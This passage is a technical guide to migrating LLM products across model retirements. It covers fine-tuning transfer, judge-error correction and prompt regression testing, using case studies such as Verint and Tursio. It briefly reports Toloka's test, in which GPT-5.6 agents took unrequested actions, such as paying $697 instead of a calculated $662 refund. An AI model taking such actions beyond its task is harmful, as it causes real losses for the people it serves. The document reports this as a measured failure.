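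Migrations tended to happen earlier when the notice period was longer. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimates that 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models came after shutdown, compared with 66% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. In Kim's statistical model, doubling the notice period cuts the odds of a late migration by a little over 60%.

Much of that pattern depends on OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building assistants, which OpenAI shut down after a year's notice. Only about 14% of its migrations were late, but developers had to rewrite code to leave it, which may have encouraged them to plan. For the other retirements with enough data, the share of late migrations before correction was 79–98% with two to four months' notice and 59–97% with six to eight months. Longer notice probably helps, but six months is not enough to get most developers to migrate in time.

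A deadline may also have less effect if it can be moved. Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026, and developers migrated away from it at a rate of 23 to 29 migrations a week, with no surge around either date. By contrast, in the week after three of Anthropic's shutdowns, migrations ran at 25 times their earlier rate.

Experience didn't seem to help much. In the 85 projects Kim found that had gone through at least two retirements, 73% of first migrations were late, and so were 73% of later ones. Kim recommends an automatic check that compares the model names in a program with the providers' retirement lists and raises an error before the shutdown. OpenAI's API now includes shutdown dates in a form this check can read.

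### Six lines or 693

Kim also measured how much code each migration changed. The retrieval applications in the table below search a collection of documents and add the results to the prompt.

| Application | Migrations | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Agent or tools | 506 | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieval | 307 | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned | 62 | 14 | 693 |

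The fine-tuned figure comes from only 62 migrations, and the gap was smaller among the commits that people had checked. In those commits, prompt-only applications needed a median of 7 lines, and the medians for the other three types ranged from 224 to 411.

The method may also exaggerate the gap. Kim classified applications by the code in each change, so a large change was more likely to include something about fine-tuning. If a developer replaced a fine-tuned model by editing one model name, the application could look as if it used only a prompt.

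Lines of code are also a poor measure of expert time. An AI assistant can write 693 lines in minutes, and one was credited in 43% of the matched commits. Labelling new examples can take weeks without adding any code.

A six-line change also doesn't show that the old prompt still worked. Only 8% of the matched commits changed a prompt, and 4.5% mentioned an evaluation or regression tests. Most developers seem to have changed the model's name without testing the result. Tursio, which tested its product, needed a couple of weeks per migration even with its improved procedure.

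### Why a fine-tuned model depends on its base

A new model may not have the matrices that an old adapter corrects. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem for adapters that learn one person's preferences on a phone. In one of its upgrades, from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B, the old adapter can't run on the new model. The old model has 28 layers, all with ordinary attention, while the new one has 24, of which 18 use a different mechanism with different matrices. The vocabulary also grew from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000.

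An adapter can be compatible with a new version of a model and still perform worse on it. Chen and colleagues trained adapters to predict how each of 19 people would tag films, then moved them unchanged to a later version of Qwen3-4B with the same architecture. Accuracy fell from 58.9% to 51.6%, and the model got 23% of its previously correct answers wrong. Further training had changed each layer's inputs, so the adapters' corrections no longer suited them. The new version scored 44.5% with a general film-tagging adapter, so the personal adapters kept about half of their advantage.

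Developers may also not control the update schedule. Apple updated the model on its devices at least three times in roughly the year up to June 2026, and according to its documentation, each adapter works with only one version of the model.

The training examples, the tests and the written quality standard don't depend on any particular model's weights. The travel assistant's developer can train another model on the same itineraries, check its answers with the same validators, and give the same guidelines to new labellers. With reinforcement fine-tuning, the requests and scoring functions also carry over.

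Training data, prompts and tests carry over to a new model only if the team keeps them. *LoRA-X*, which proposes a way to move adapters without training data, notes that privacy or licensing rules often make the original data inaccessible. OpenAI scheduled both its stored-prompt feature and its evaluation platform to shut down on 30 November 2026, so customers had to move their prompts and tests elsewhere. Saved material may also need updating, since an itinerary from 2024 can teach a new model an entry rule that no longer exists.

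### OpenAI's fine-tuning wind-down

OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 to all its API customers in August 2023. By April 2024, according to OpenAI, thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models. In May 2026, OpenAI told developers that it was closing the service in stages. The table combines the timetable for that closure with the shutdown dates of the base models. Some of the shutdown dates come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

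| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can't start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can't train new ones |
| 23 October 2026 | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini shut down |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can't train new models |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions shut down, along with all fine-tuned versions |

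OpenAI told customers that their fine-tuned models would keep running until it retired the base models. For GPT-4.1, that turned out to be eight days after training ended. In May, a developer in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, asked whether the money spent on tuning GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted. The developer listed the models then open to tuning as the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini, all of which will be gone by mid-January. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but they have to ask its sales team.

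OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Customers can't fine-tune Luna on OpenAI's platform, so a team that fine-tuned one of the older models and stays with OpenAI has to get the same behaviour from a prompt. The team can still put a few of its training examples in the prompt and use the rest to test the results or run a prompt optimizer.

A recommended replacement may not last long either. In its April 2026 notice of the October shutdowns, OpenAI listed GPT-5.4 nano as the replacement for fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano. On 1 October, it announced that it would shut down GPT-5.4 nano in April 2027.

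Microsoft extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on its own platform, where fine-tuned GPT-4o can run until 31 March 2027, eleven weeks longer than at OpenAI. It invited OpenAI's customers to bring their training data and fine-tune again there, but new customers had to start by 31 March 2026, more than a month before OpenAI announced its wind-down.

Google and Amazon still offer fine-tuning, but a tuned version of a closed model works only as long as the provider keeps the base model running. A team that tunes an open-weight model can keep its own copy of the base.

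### Adding the old difference to the new model

Teams with access to the weights can try to carry over the changes that fine-tuning made. The simplest method takes the difference between the tuned and untuned versions of the old model and adds it to the new model:

θ_new + (θ_tuned − θ_old)

If fine-tuning raised one weight from 0.50 to 0.53, and the same weight is 0.48 in the new model, the method adds 0.03 to make it 0.51. It does this for every weight, so the two models must have the same architecture, with matrices of the same sizes in the same places. It also assumes that fine-tuning the new model would have changed its weights in roughly the same way.

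Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, using the 8-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.0 and 3.1. They took the changes that Meta's instruction training had made to Llama 3.0's weights and added them to the untuned Llama 3.1. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Tuned 3.0 | Untuned 3.1 | Untuned 3.1 plus old difference | Tuned 3.1 |
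|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 81.1 | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.8 | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 64.9 | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 76.6 | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 |

Without any training, the combined model follows instructions better than either of Meta's tuned versions. On the other three tests, it scores about the same as the old tuned model and well below the new one. Adding the difference mostly preserved the results of the old tuning, and the model gained little from the newer version.

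A second experiment is closer to what a product team would do. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on about 17,000 Turkish examples and added the resulting weight changes to Llama 3.1 Instruct. The new model's accuracy on Turkish questions rose from 27.7% to 43.2%, matching the old tuned model. For Sinhala, the new model already beat the old tuned one, and adding the weight changes lowered its score slightly. A team should therefore first test the new model without the old tuning.

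The method can also fail badly. Lin and colleagues treated five stages in the training of OLMo 2, an open model, as successive versions. The last stage scored 65.5% on GSM8K before fine-tuning. Adding the weight changes from fine-tuning the previous stage raised this to 77.1%, slightly above the 75.5% from fine-tuning the last stage directly. Adding the changes from fine-tuning the earliest stage lowered it to 19.6%. The method works best when the two models' weights are close together, and a team can find out whether it works with little effort by trying it and running the tests.

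Even a bad transfer can be a useful starting point for more training. After further fine-tuning, the model that had dropped to 19.6% reached 78.6%, about three points above the model fine-tuned directly. However, it had two rounds of fine-tuning on the same examples, one of them through the difference transferred from the old model.

### Moving an adapter

For a LoRA adapter, the difference between the tuned and untuned weights is BA, so adding that difference to a new model means loading the old adapter on it. *PortLLM* proposed this as a way to avoid retraining. *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the reused adapter did worse on the new model than on its original base but better than no adapter, much as Chen and colleagues found with film tags.

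ReLoRA uses the old adapter as a starting point for training. It mixes the adapter with a compressed version of the changes to the base model, tries 20 sets of proportions, and trains from the best mix. Early in training, a penalty keeps the adapter close to this starting point. On the MNLI test of sentence pairs, ReLoRA reached 91% accuracy in 8 hours, while training a new adapter took 71 hours.

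That comparison overstates ReLoRA's advantage, because the new adapter finished at only 91.6% and so spent much of its time on the last few tenths of a point. Xu and colleagues also simulated updates by training models on extra data, which may change them less than a real update would. Both methods used the full training set of about 393,000 labelled examples, so ReLoRA saves computing time but no labelling. The saved computing time matters most to a company with thousands of adapters. Xu and colleagues estimate that retraining 2,000 adapters at four hours each would take 8,000 hours on a graphics processor.

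Transferring fine-tuning is harder when the old and new models have different architectures. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* suggests deleting layers from the deeper model or repeating the last layer of the shallower one, but only as ideas for future versions of its method. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *LoRASuite*, match layers and attention heads between the two models, convert the adapter, and train it briefly. Chen and colleagues tried this on an upgrade from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini. The converted adapter scored 8.9% on film tags, while the new model scored 26.3% with no adapter. Training the converted adapter on up to 100 labelled examples raised its score only to 26.2%. Li and colleagues' code didn't support these models, so Chen and colleagues had to write their own version, and their result doesn't show that the method fails elsewhere.

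In *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates*, Gu, Fu and colleagues instead change the original training so that the adapter survives updates better. This helps only teams that plan for an update before they train.

Soft prompts, the trained vectors used in prompt tuning, had similar problems earlier. Lin and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Lester and colleagues, which found that reusing soft prompts on another model was possible but difficult, even when the two models were the same size.

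### Using the old model as a teacher

Chen and colleagues avoid moving weights altogether. Their system, Heirloom, runs the old tuned model on saved inputs and records its answers. It then trains a new adapter on the new model to reproduce them. For film tags, it records the old model's probability for each of the 15 tags and minimises

KL(p_old ∥ p_new)

averaged over the saved films, where p_old and p_new are the two models' probabilities for the tags. The models can have different layers and vocabularies, because only the answers have to match. The team also doesn't need the original labels.

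The table shows accuracy on film tags, in percent, for three upgrades to a different architecture.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tuned model | 54.3 | 58.9 | 57.0 |
| New model, eight labelled examples in the prompt | 39.4 | 49.8 | 50.9 |
| New model, trained on the old model's answers | 56.2 | 59.5 | 56.7 |
| New model, retrained on the original labels | 56.7 | 61.2 | 57.2 |

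Learning from the old model worked almost as well as retraining on the labels. Putting the eight most similar labelled films in the prompt worked much less well, but these models are small, and a larger one might make better use of the examples.

A new model trained on the old model's outputs tends to copy its mistakes along with its correct answers. In a test on writing news headlines, retraining on people's real headlines worked better than retraining on the old model's outputs. The test used only ten people's articles, but itineraries are more like headlines than like tags, so the travel assistant's developer should prefer the original target answers if they still have them.

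The old model also has to be running when the team collects its answers. A customer of a closed model should therefore check that the provider's terms allow training on the model's answers and, if they do, save a large set of requests and answers before the shutdown. Most of the developers in Kim's study would have been too late to do this.

### Keeping one model for good

A team can avoid model retirement by downloading an open-weight model, running it on its own machines and never updating it. The prompt or adapter then keeps running on the model it was made for. Updates to the serving software can still change the output slightly, so the team has to keep that software fixed too or retest after each update.

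The team pays for the machines whether or not anyone uses them. At $1.75 an hour, the price in the earlier adapter-training example, renting one graphics processor costs about $30,700 over two years. A second one, in case the first fails, brings the total to about $61,300. That is more than four times the $14,200 estimated for the travel assistant with a cached prompt, and it doesn't include the cost of an engineer to maintain the machines. A team with its own hardware, or with enough traffic to keep it busy, would pay less per request.

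A hosting company can run the same open-weight model more cheaply by sharing machines between customers. If it stops offering the model, the team can take the weights to another company. Customers of a closed model can't do this. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, but that doesn't give developers access to them.

A team that freezes its model also misses later improvements, such as the rise in the tuned Llama model's score on competition maths from 28.8% in version 3.0 to 50.3% in version 3.1. Freezing a model makes most sense for a narrow task that rarely changes, such as extracting measurements from heart-scan reports. The travel assistant would need a way to look up current visa rules, because a frozen model has no information about changes made after its training ended.

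## How can a team check a prompt on a new model and repair it?

To check an old prompt, a team can run it on the old and new models with the same test items and see which items changed. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the requirements, including those the prompt leaves out.
2. Build a validator for each requirement and measure how often it is wrong.
3. Run the old prompt, unchanged, on both models.
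4. Compare the results by item and by type of input.
5. Repair only what failed.
6. Run all the tests again, including those that passed.

A team can do most of the work in steps 1 and 2 before a new model appears. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, argue that prompts are specifications of behaviour, so teams should keep them under version control and retest them whenever the model changes.

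### Writing down what the product needs

The prompt contains only the stated requirements, and Yang and colleagues found that severe regressions mostly affected unstated ones. Someone can find these by reading a few dozen of the old model's outputs and noting everything users would miss if it were gone. For example, the travel assistant may always have given prices in the traveller's own currency, although nobody asked it to. Old complaints also show what users cared about.

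A requirement should be clear enough that two people applying it reach the same verdict. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey and colleagues describe how Verint, a customer-service software company, replaced the model behind a question-answering service. One test question asked which benefits a person could claim after voluntary redundancy, and the model's answer left some out. Two graders passed it and a third called it incomplete. The team tried failing an answer only if the omission would cause the user a problem, but this produced too many ambiguous cases. It settled on the simpler rule that if a question asks for a list, an answer that misses any item is wrong.

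Requirements should also cover what the model must not do. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* (2026) reports a test of agents on simulated company databases. A run passed only if the final database exactly matched the one an expert had specified. This rule catches a duplicate ticket or a needless notification, which a validator that checked only for the requested change would miss.

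The test items need some variety. Tursio's 110 migration questions come in three levels of difficulty. Tripathi and colleagues explain that the moderate ones include rewordings of easy questions and questions that had failed before. The hard ones imply a filter or sort that the user never mentions. For the travel assistant, a hard item might be a request for a weekend in Geneva from someone who mentions living in Lyon but doesn't mention crossing a border.

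### How far to trust a judge model

Verint's service handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions. A model receives a question and source texts, and must answer from those texts or reply that it can't. The team considered five automatic metrics for the answers: three from RAGAS, a public toolkit, and two judge models that used the team's own prompts.

To find out how often the metrics were wrong, three people graded 146 answers without seeing the metrics' results. The answers were a random sample from the outputs of all the candidate models. Of these, 66 were answers to questions from HotpotQA, 55 to questions from an internal customer-service set, and 25 to questions from SQuAD, another public set. The team later dropped SQuAD because it yielded too few wrong answers to show how the metrics handled them.

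The table shows the estimated share of correct and wrong answers that each metric passed, in percent.

| Metric | Internal: correct | Internal: wrong | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verint's judge, given the full sources | 90.5 | 37.5 | 88.3 | 10.0 |
| Verint's judge, given a reference answer | 85.7 | 50.0 | 85.0 | 30.0 |
| RAGAS correctness | 76.2 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 20.0 |
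| RAGAS faithfulness | 88.1 | 75.0 | 80.0 | 90.0 |
| RAGAS relevance | 81.0 | 81.2 | 66.7 | 40.0 |

On the internal set, the relevance metric passed wrong answers as often as correct ones, so it was useless for telling them apart. Verint used the judge with the full sources, which performed best on both sets but still passed more than a third of the wrong answers on one of them.

A team can correct for such errors if it knows how common they are. Call the share of correct answers that the judge passes its true-positive rate (TPR), and the share of wrong answers that it passes its false-positive rate (FPR). If a share q of all answers is correct, the judge will on average pass

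observed = TPR × q + FPR × (1 − q)

and solving for q gives

q = (observed − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If Verint's judge passes 80% of a model's answers on HotpotQA, the true pass rate is about (0.80 − 0.10) / (0.883 − 0.10), or 89%. On the internal set, the same score gives (0.80 − 0.375) / (0.905 − 0.375), or about 80%. The raw score is right on the internal set only because the judge's wrong passes and wrong failures cancel out at that level. If the judge passed 60% of the answers there, the corrected figure would be about 42%.

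An imperfect judge also shrinks the measured difference between two models, as you can see by subtracting the first equation for one model from the same equation for the other. On Verint's internal set, a true drop of 10 points would appear as 5.3, which a team could easily dismiss as noise.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the judge's error rates. Verint's false-positive rate for the internal set is based on 14 wrong answers, five of which the judge passed, and its 90% interval runs from 19% to 58%. Over that range, an observed score of 80% could be corrected to anywhere from 85% down to 68%. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) calculate that narrowing the corrected score's interval to less than ten points takes about 200 hand-graded answers for a judge that passes 90% of correct answers, 30% of wrong ones and 30%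 of answers overall. They suggest grading ten correct and ten wrong answers first, then using the judge's errors on those to choose how many more of each kind to grade.

The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models' answers. Verint considered this reasonable because its judge could consult reference material. But a new model may write wrong answers that sound more convincing, and the judge's scores would then show an improvement that isn't there. A team can guard against this with little effort by grading some answers from each model separately.

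### Running the old prompt on both models

On the first run, the team should change only the model. If it also rewrites the prompt, it can't tell whether a new failure came from the model or the rewrite. Settings such as reasoning effort should also stay the same where the new model accepts them.

The two runs should also happen close together. Toloka ran GPT-5.5 in April and May 2026 and GPT-5.6 in July, so it couldn't rule out that a hidden change in OpenAI's service caused part of the difference it found. A team that migrates late, like most of the migrators in Kim's study, can compare the new model only with outputs it has saved.

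### Comparing item by item

Suppose the travel assistant passes 160 of 200 test items on the old model and 164 on the new one. Ten items that failed before now pass, but six that passed before, or 3% of the test set, now fail. The score has still risen by two percentage points.

An exact paired test uses only the 16 items that changed. If gains and losses were equally likely, the chance of a split at least as uneven as ten to six would be

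p = 2 × Σₖ₌₀⁶ C(16, k) / 2¹⁶ ≈ 0.45

so the rise is no evidence that the new model is better.

Now suppose that 80 of the items are foreign trips, and that all six failures are on foreign trips and all ten gains are on domestic ones. The score then drops by 7.5 points on foreign trips and rises by 8.3 on domestic trips. Tested separately, the drop has a p-value of 0.03 and the rise has one of 0.002. In the overall average, these two real changes mostly cancel out, leaving a small, meaningless one. The team has to choose the types of input before it sees the results, because with enough categories one of them will look bad by chance.

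Real updates show the same pattern. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* covers 900 questions on science and other graduate subjects, hard mathematics, and instruction following. It counts a question as changed only if its pass rate moved by at least 20 points and the difference is statistically significant. The table shows the two consecutive updates from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Update | Test | Score change (points) | Items improved (%) | Items regressed (%) |
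|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate subjects | +2.3 | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Hard mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0 | 6.0 |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3 | 8.3 |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate subjects | +1.4 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Hard mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0 | 15.0 |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7 | 13.3 |

For their study, Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models got some answers right and some wrong. An easier test set would show fewer changes in either direction.

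They also checked how well a single run per model would have detected regressions. Across all their comparisons, 202 items had reliably regressed. The single runs went from pass to fail on only 87 of those, and on 88 items that had not reliably regressed. So if a team runs everything once and then repeats only the items that newly failed, it will rule out false alarms but miss more than half of the real regressions.

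Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, calculates that three runs per item give a reliability of 0.90. That figure describes how consistently a whole test separates its easy items from its hard ones, and is less helpful for a single item. If an item passes all three runs on the old model and fails all three on the new one, an exact test gives p = 0.10. With four runs on each model, the same reversal gives p = 0.03. A sensible compromise is to run every item a few times, compare the totals for each type of input, and add runs for the items that matter most to the product.

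Cacioli's results also support sorting by type. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 on 2,000 exam questions. On the questions where change was detectable, it improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics. Qwen 3 improved on Qwen 2.5 in every subject but law. Qwen's law result is weaker evidence, because shuffling the answers between the two versions could produce as many losses overall.

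Toloka's test was closer to a working product. Toloka ran 711 company workflows five times on each model. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 62.0% of them and GPT-5.5 completed 65.7%, although Sol scored higher on seven of eight public tests of agents. Sol did better in only one of the six types of business, manufacturing.

Toloka then had a language model review every workflow that had gone from at least four successes in five to at most one, or the reverse. Across four comparisons with two GPT-5.6 models, there were 123 such regressions and 30 improvements. In about 70 of the regressions, the agent had taken an extra action or written a wrong value. In one, for example, it correctly calculated a refund of $662 but then paid $697. The agent had failed to find the necessary information in only three or four of the regressions.

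Sorting failures like this shows where a repair might help. Better search instructions would have fixed almost none of them, but an instruction to compare the refund with the calculation before paying would at least be worth testing. The review also found faults in the grading, such as a task the agent failed for leaving a time-zone suffix off a correct timestamp. Excluding all the suspect tasks barely changed Toloka's totals, but a team that skipped the review could have spent time repairing a prompt that was fine.

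### How Verint chose a replacement

Verint had to replace Claude 3 Haiku, which was approaching retirement. Eleven models had passed its checks on cost, bias, privacy and licensing. The team first dropped any that couldn't produce the XML format its software reads. It then used the old prompt to compare the rest with the old model on correctness, refusals, speed and style. The table gives the estimated change in the share of correct answers, in percentage points.

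| Candidate | Internal set | HotpotQA | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | +12.8 | +8.2 | Passed, but expensive and missing from some regions |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +9.9 | +7.2 | Dropped as too slow |
| Qwen3-32B | +9.8 | +6.4 | Chosen as the main model |
| Qwen3-235B | +9.1 | +5.6 | Passed, but missing from some regions |
| Nova Pro | +5.6 | +6.8 | Passed, but expensive |
| Nova 2 Lite | +4.9 | +4.8 | Chosen for requests that include files |
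| Nova Lite | +0.7 | +2.4 | Dropped for no clear gain |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.6 | +3.4 | Dropped for no clear gain |
| Nova Micro | −9.3 | −1.3 | Dropped as less accurate |
| GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | – | – | Dropped for format errors |

The team also tried Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on, but this raised the share of badly styled answers on the internal set from 2.1% to 7.5%.

The estimates come from a Bayesian version of the judge correction. The method repeatedly draws plausible values for the judge's error rates, based on the hand-graded answers, rather than fixing the rates at their averages. For each draw, it computes the probability that each answer is correct given the judge's verdict, then takes the difference between the two models. The spread of these differences gives a 90% interval that reflects both the small test sets and the uncertainty about the judge.

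This calculation makes the questionable assumption that, before the judge's verdict, every answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. Most answers were right, so the assumption pulls the estimates down. The judge passed 81.9% of Qwen3-32B's answers on the internal set, from which this calculation gives an estimate of 60.8% correct, while the simple formula gives 84%. The estimated differences between models are probably too small as well. Both calculations keep the models in the judge's order, so the ranking in the table is more reliable than the numbers.

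Verint was also stricter than its written procedure, which called for dropping models that got measurably worse. It dropped Nova Lite and Gemma because their intervals included zero. With test sets this small, a model exactly as good as the old one would almost always be dropped under that rule. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that they may have eliminated some models unnecessarily.

### Repairing only what failed

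Six of the nine models that Verint compared in full clearly beat Claude 3 Haiku using a prompt written for Claude 3 Haiku. Only one of the nine needed a change to the prompt before the full comparison. Qwen3-32B also made format errors at first, which the team fixed by adding examples of correctly formatted output.

Tursio has dozens of prompts and works in a similar way. Its engineers run the 110 questions on the new model, rewrite only the prompts that caused failures, and repeat until everything passes. Then they run the product's ordinary regression tests. If one of those fails, they extend the set of questions and start again.

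A travel assistant has a single system prompt, so the developer repairs only what failed by making the smallest edit that addresses the failure. If visa warnings no longer appear for foreign trips, the developer adds a sentence about visas or clarifies the existing one, and leaves the rest alone. The developer must still rerun every item afterwards because, as Badagi and colleagues point out, an edit that helps 90% of cases may break some of the other 10%.

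Verint also tested whether a general rewrite would help on Nova 2 Lite, using five new prompts. Two followed Amazon's written advice for the model, one came from Amazon's automatic optimizer, and two came from MIPROv2, an optimizer in the DSPy toolkit that searches for good combinations of instructions and examples. The table shows the change in correct answers from the old prompt, in points, with 90% intervals.

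| New prompt | Internal set | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Key instructions in capitals | +2.6 (−2.0 to 7.6) | +1.7 (−1.1 to 4.6) |
| The same, plus a request for evidence | +2.0 (−2.3 to 6.5) | 0.0 (−2.7 to 2.6) |
| Amazon's optimizer | +2.5 (−1.6 to 7.0) | −3.3 (−6.6 to −0.1) |
| MIPROv2, scored by the judge model | +6.6 (1.7 to 12.2) | −2.2 (−5.9 to 1.4) |
| MIPROv2, scored by word overlap | +8.0 (3.0 to 13.7) | −0.5 (−4.0 to 3.1) |

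None of the five was clearly better on both sets. The MIPROv2 prompts did well on the internal set, where they also made the model refuse to answer three times as often. Verint prefers a refusal to a wrong answer, so this counts in the prompts' favour. But they didn't produce the same gain on HotpotQA, which is odd, since the optimizer had trained on HotpotQA questions. The intervals are wide enough that any of the hand-written prompts could have produced a gain of a few points, so the experiment mainly rules out a large, general improvement.

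Other studies found that automatic rewriting helped. Wang and colleagues report that prompts adapted for o3 improved on the old ones by 27% on SWE-Bench, a bug-fixing test, and by 39% on Terminal-Bench, where an agent works in a computer terminal. Both tests involve long, difficult tasks in which the prompt shapes many decisions. Verint's model had to answer a question from texts it was given, and a prompt already in use for two years probably left less to gain.

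Venkataraman and colleagues extracted details from product listings, a task more like Verint's, and their gains were also small. On Nova Lite, the old prompt scored 75.1%, an automatically adapted one 76.5% and one adapted by experts 76.6%. The benefit of automation was that it cut manual iteration by 97%. Their system tries different structures and formats for the prompt but doesn't change the task description. It rejects any prompt whose output the software can't read, and returns to the last good prompt if the new one does worse in validation.

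Those safeguards matter because an optimizer that uses only errors as feedback can damage what already works. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) warns that edits based only on errors quickly overwrite important instructions in an expert's prompt, and it adds a second signal to protect them. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), the optimizer receives a report on which items its last edit fixed and which it broke before it proposes another. An optimizer also needs the right goal. In the image experiment by Jahani and colleagues, GPT-4's rewrites made the results worse because they weren't aimed at copying the target picture.

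A team doesn't need an optimizer if a small edit fixes the failure. A team that does use one should start from the old prompt and adopt the new prompt only if it performs better on items the optimizer never saw and still meets the requirements that were met before.

### Trimming a prompt

A prompt that passes its tests on the new model may contain instructions it no longer needs. OpenAI advises removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time and rerunning the same tests. For the travel assistant, the groups might be tone, length, booking, visas and sample itineraries. The developer deletes the paragraph on tone and runs all the tests. If no results get worse, the developer leaves that paragraph out and tries removing the next group from the shortened prompt.

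Removing several groups at once is quicker, but the result is harder to interpret. If the score falls, any of the deletions could be the cause, and if it doesn't, a helpful deletion may have offset a harmful one.

Starting each deletion from the shortened prompt also matters. Suppose two sentences both ask for visa warnings, and either would be enough. Deleting each one separately from the full prompt would make both seem unnecessary. But if the developer deletes one and then tries deleting the other, the warnings disappear and the tests fail.

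If a deletion breaks none of 100 relevant items, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Ten deletions that each lower the score by one point would look harmless individually but lower it by ten points together, so the developer should finish by comparing the trimmed prompt with the original. Rules that guard against events too rare for the test set, such as a user trying to talk the assistant into claiming a booking, should stay until someone has written a test for them. OpenAI likewise recommends keeping examples and style rules that express a product requirement or correct a measured fault.

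A shortened prompt may work only on the model it was shortened for. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) automatically shortened the worked examples in prompts for six models, then tried each shortened prompt on the other five. Most still worked, but one shortened for Qwen-2.5-32B failed on every other model. Keeping the long version for the next migration therefore makes sense.

### Pinning the model and keeping the files

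Pinning a snapshot gives a team time to do all of this, because the product stays on the tested model version while the developers try the new one.

Pinning a model version only postpones the work of checking and repairing prompts. In June 2026, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5's August 2025 snapshot on 11 December, sixteen months after the date in its name. A team that pins a model should start testing replacements well before the shutdown date.

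The team also needs to pin the judge model to a fixed version. When that version is retired, the team can run a new judge on the same hand-graded answers and measure its error rates. Verint's 146 grades can be reused this way, although a team should add some answers from each new product model.

That works only if the team still has the grades. The tests on OpenAI's evaluation platform became read-only on 31 October, a month before the scheduled shutdown. OpenAI told customers to move their stored prompts into their own application code and suggested Promptfoo, another testing tool, for the evaluations.

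A team can avoid this problem by keeping plain files in its own version control. These should include the prompt, the list of requirements, the test items, the validators, the hand-graded answers, and the old model's outputs, labeled with the exact model name, date and settings.
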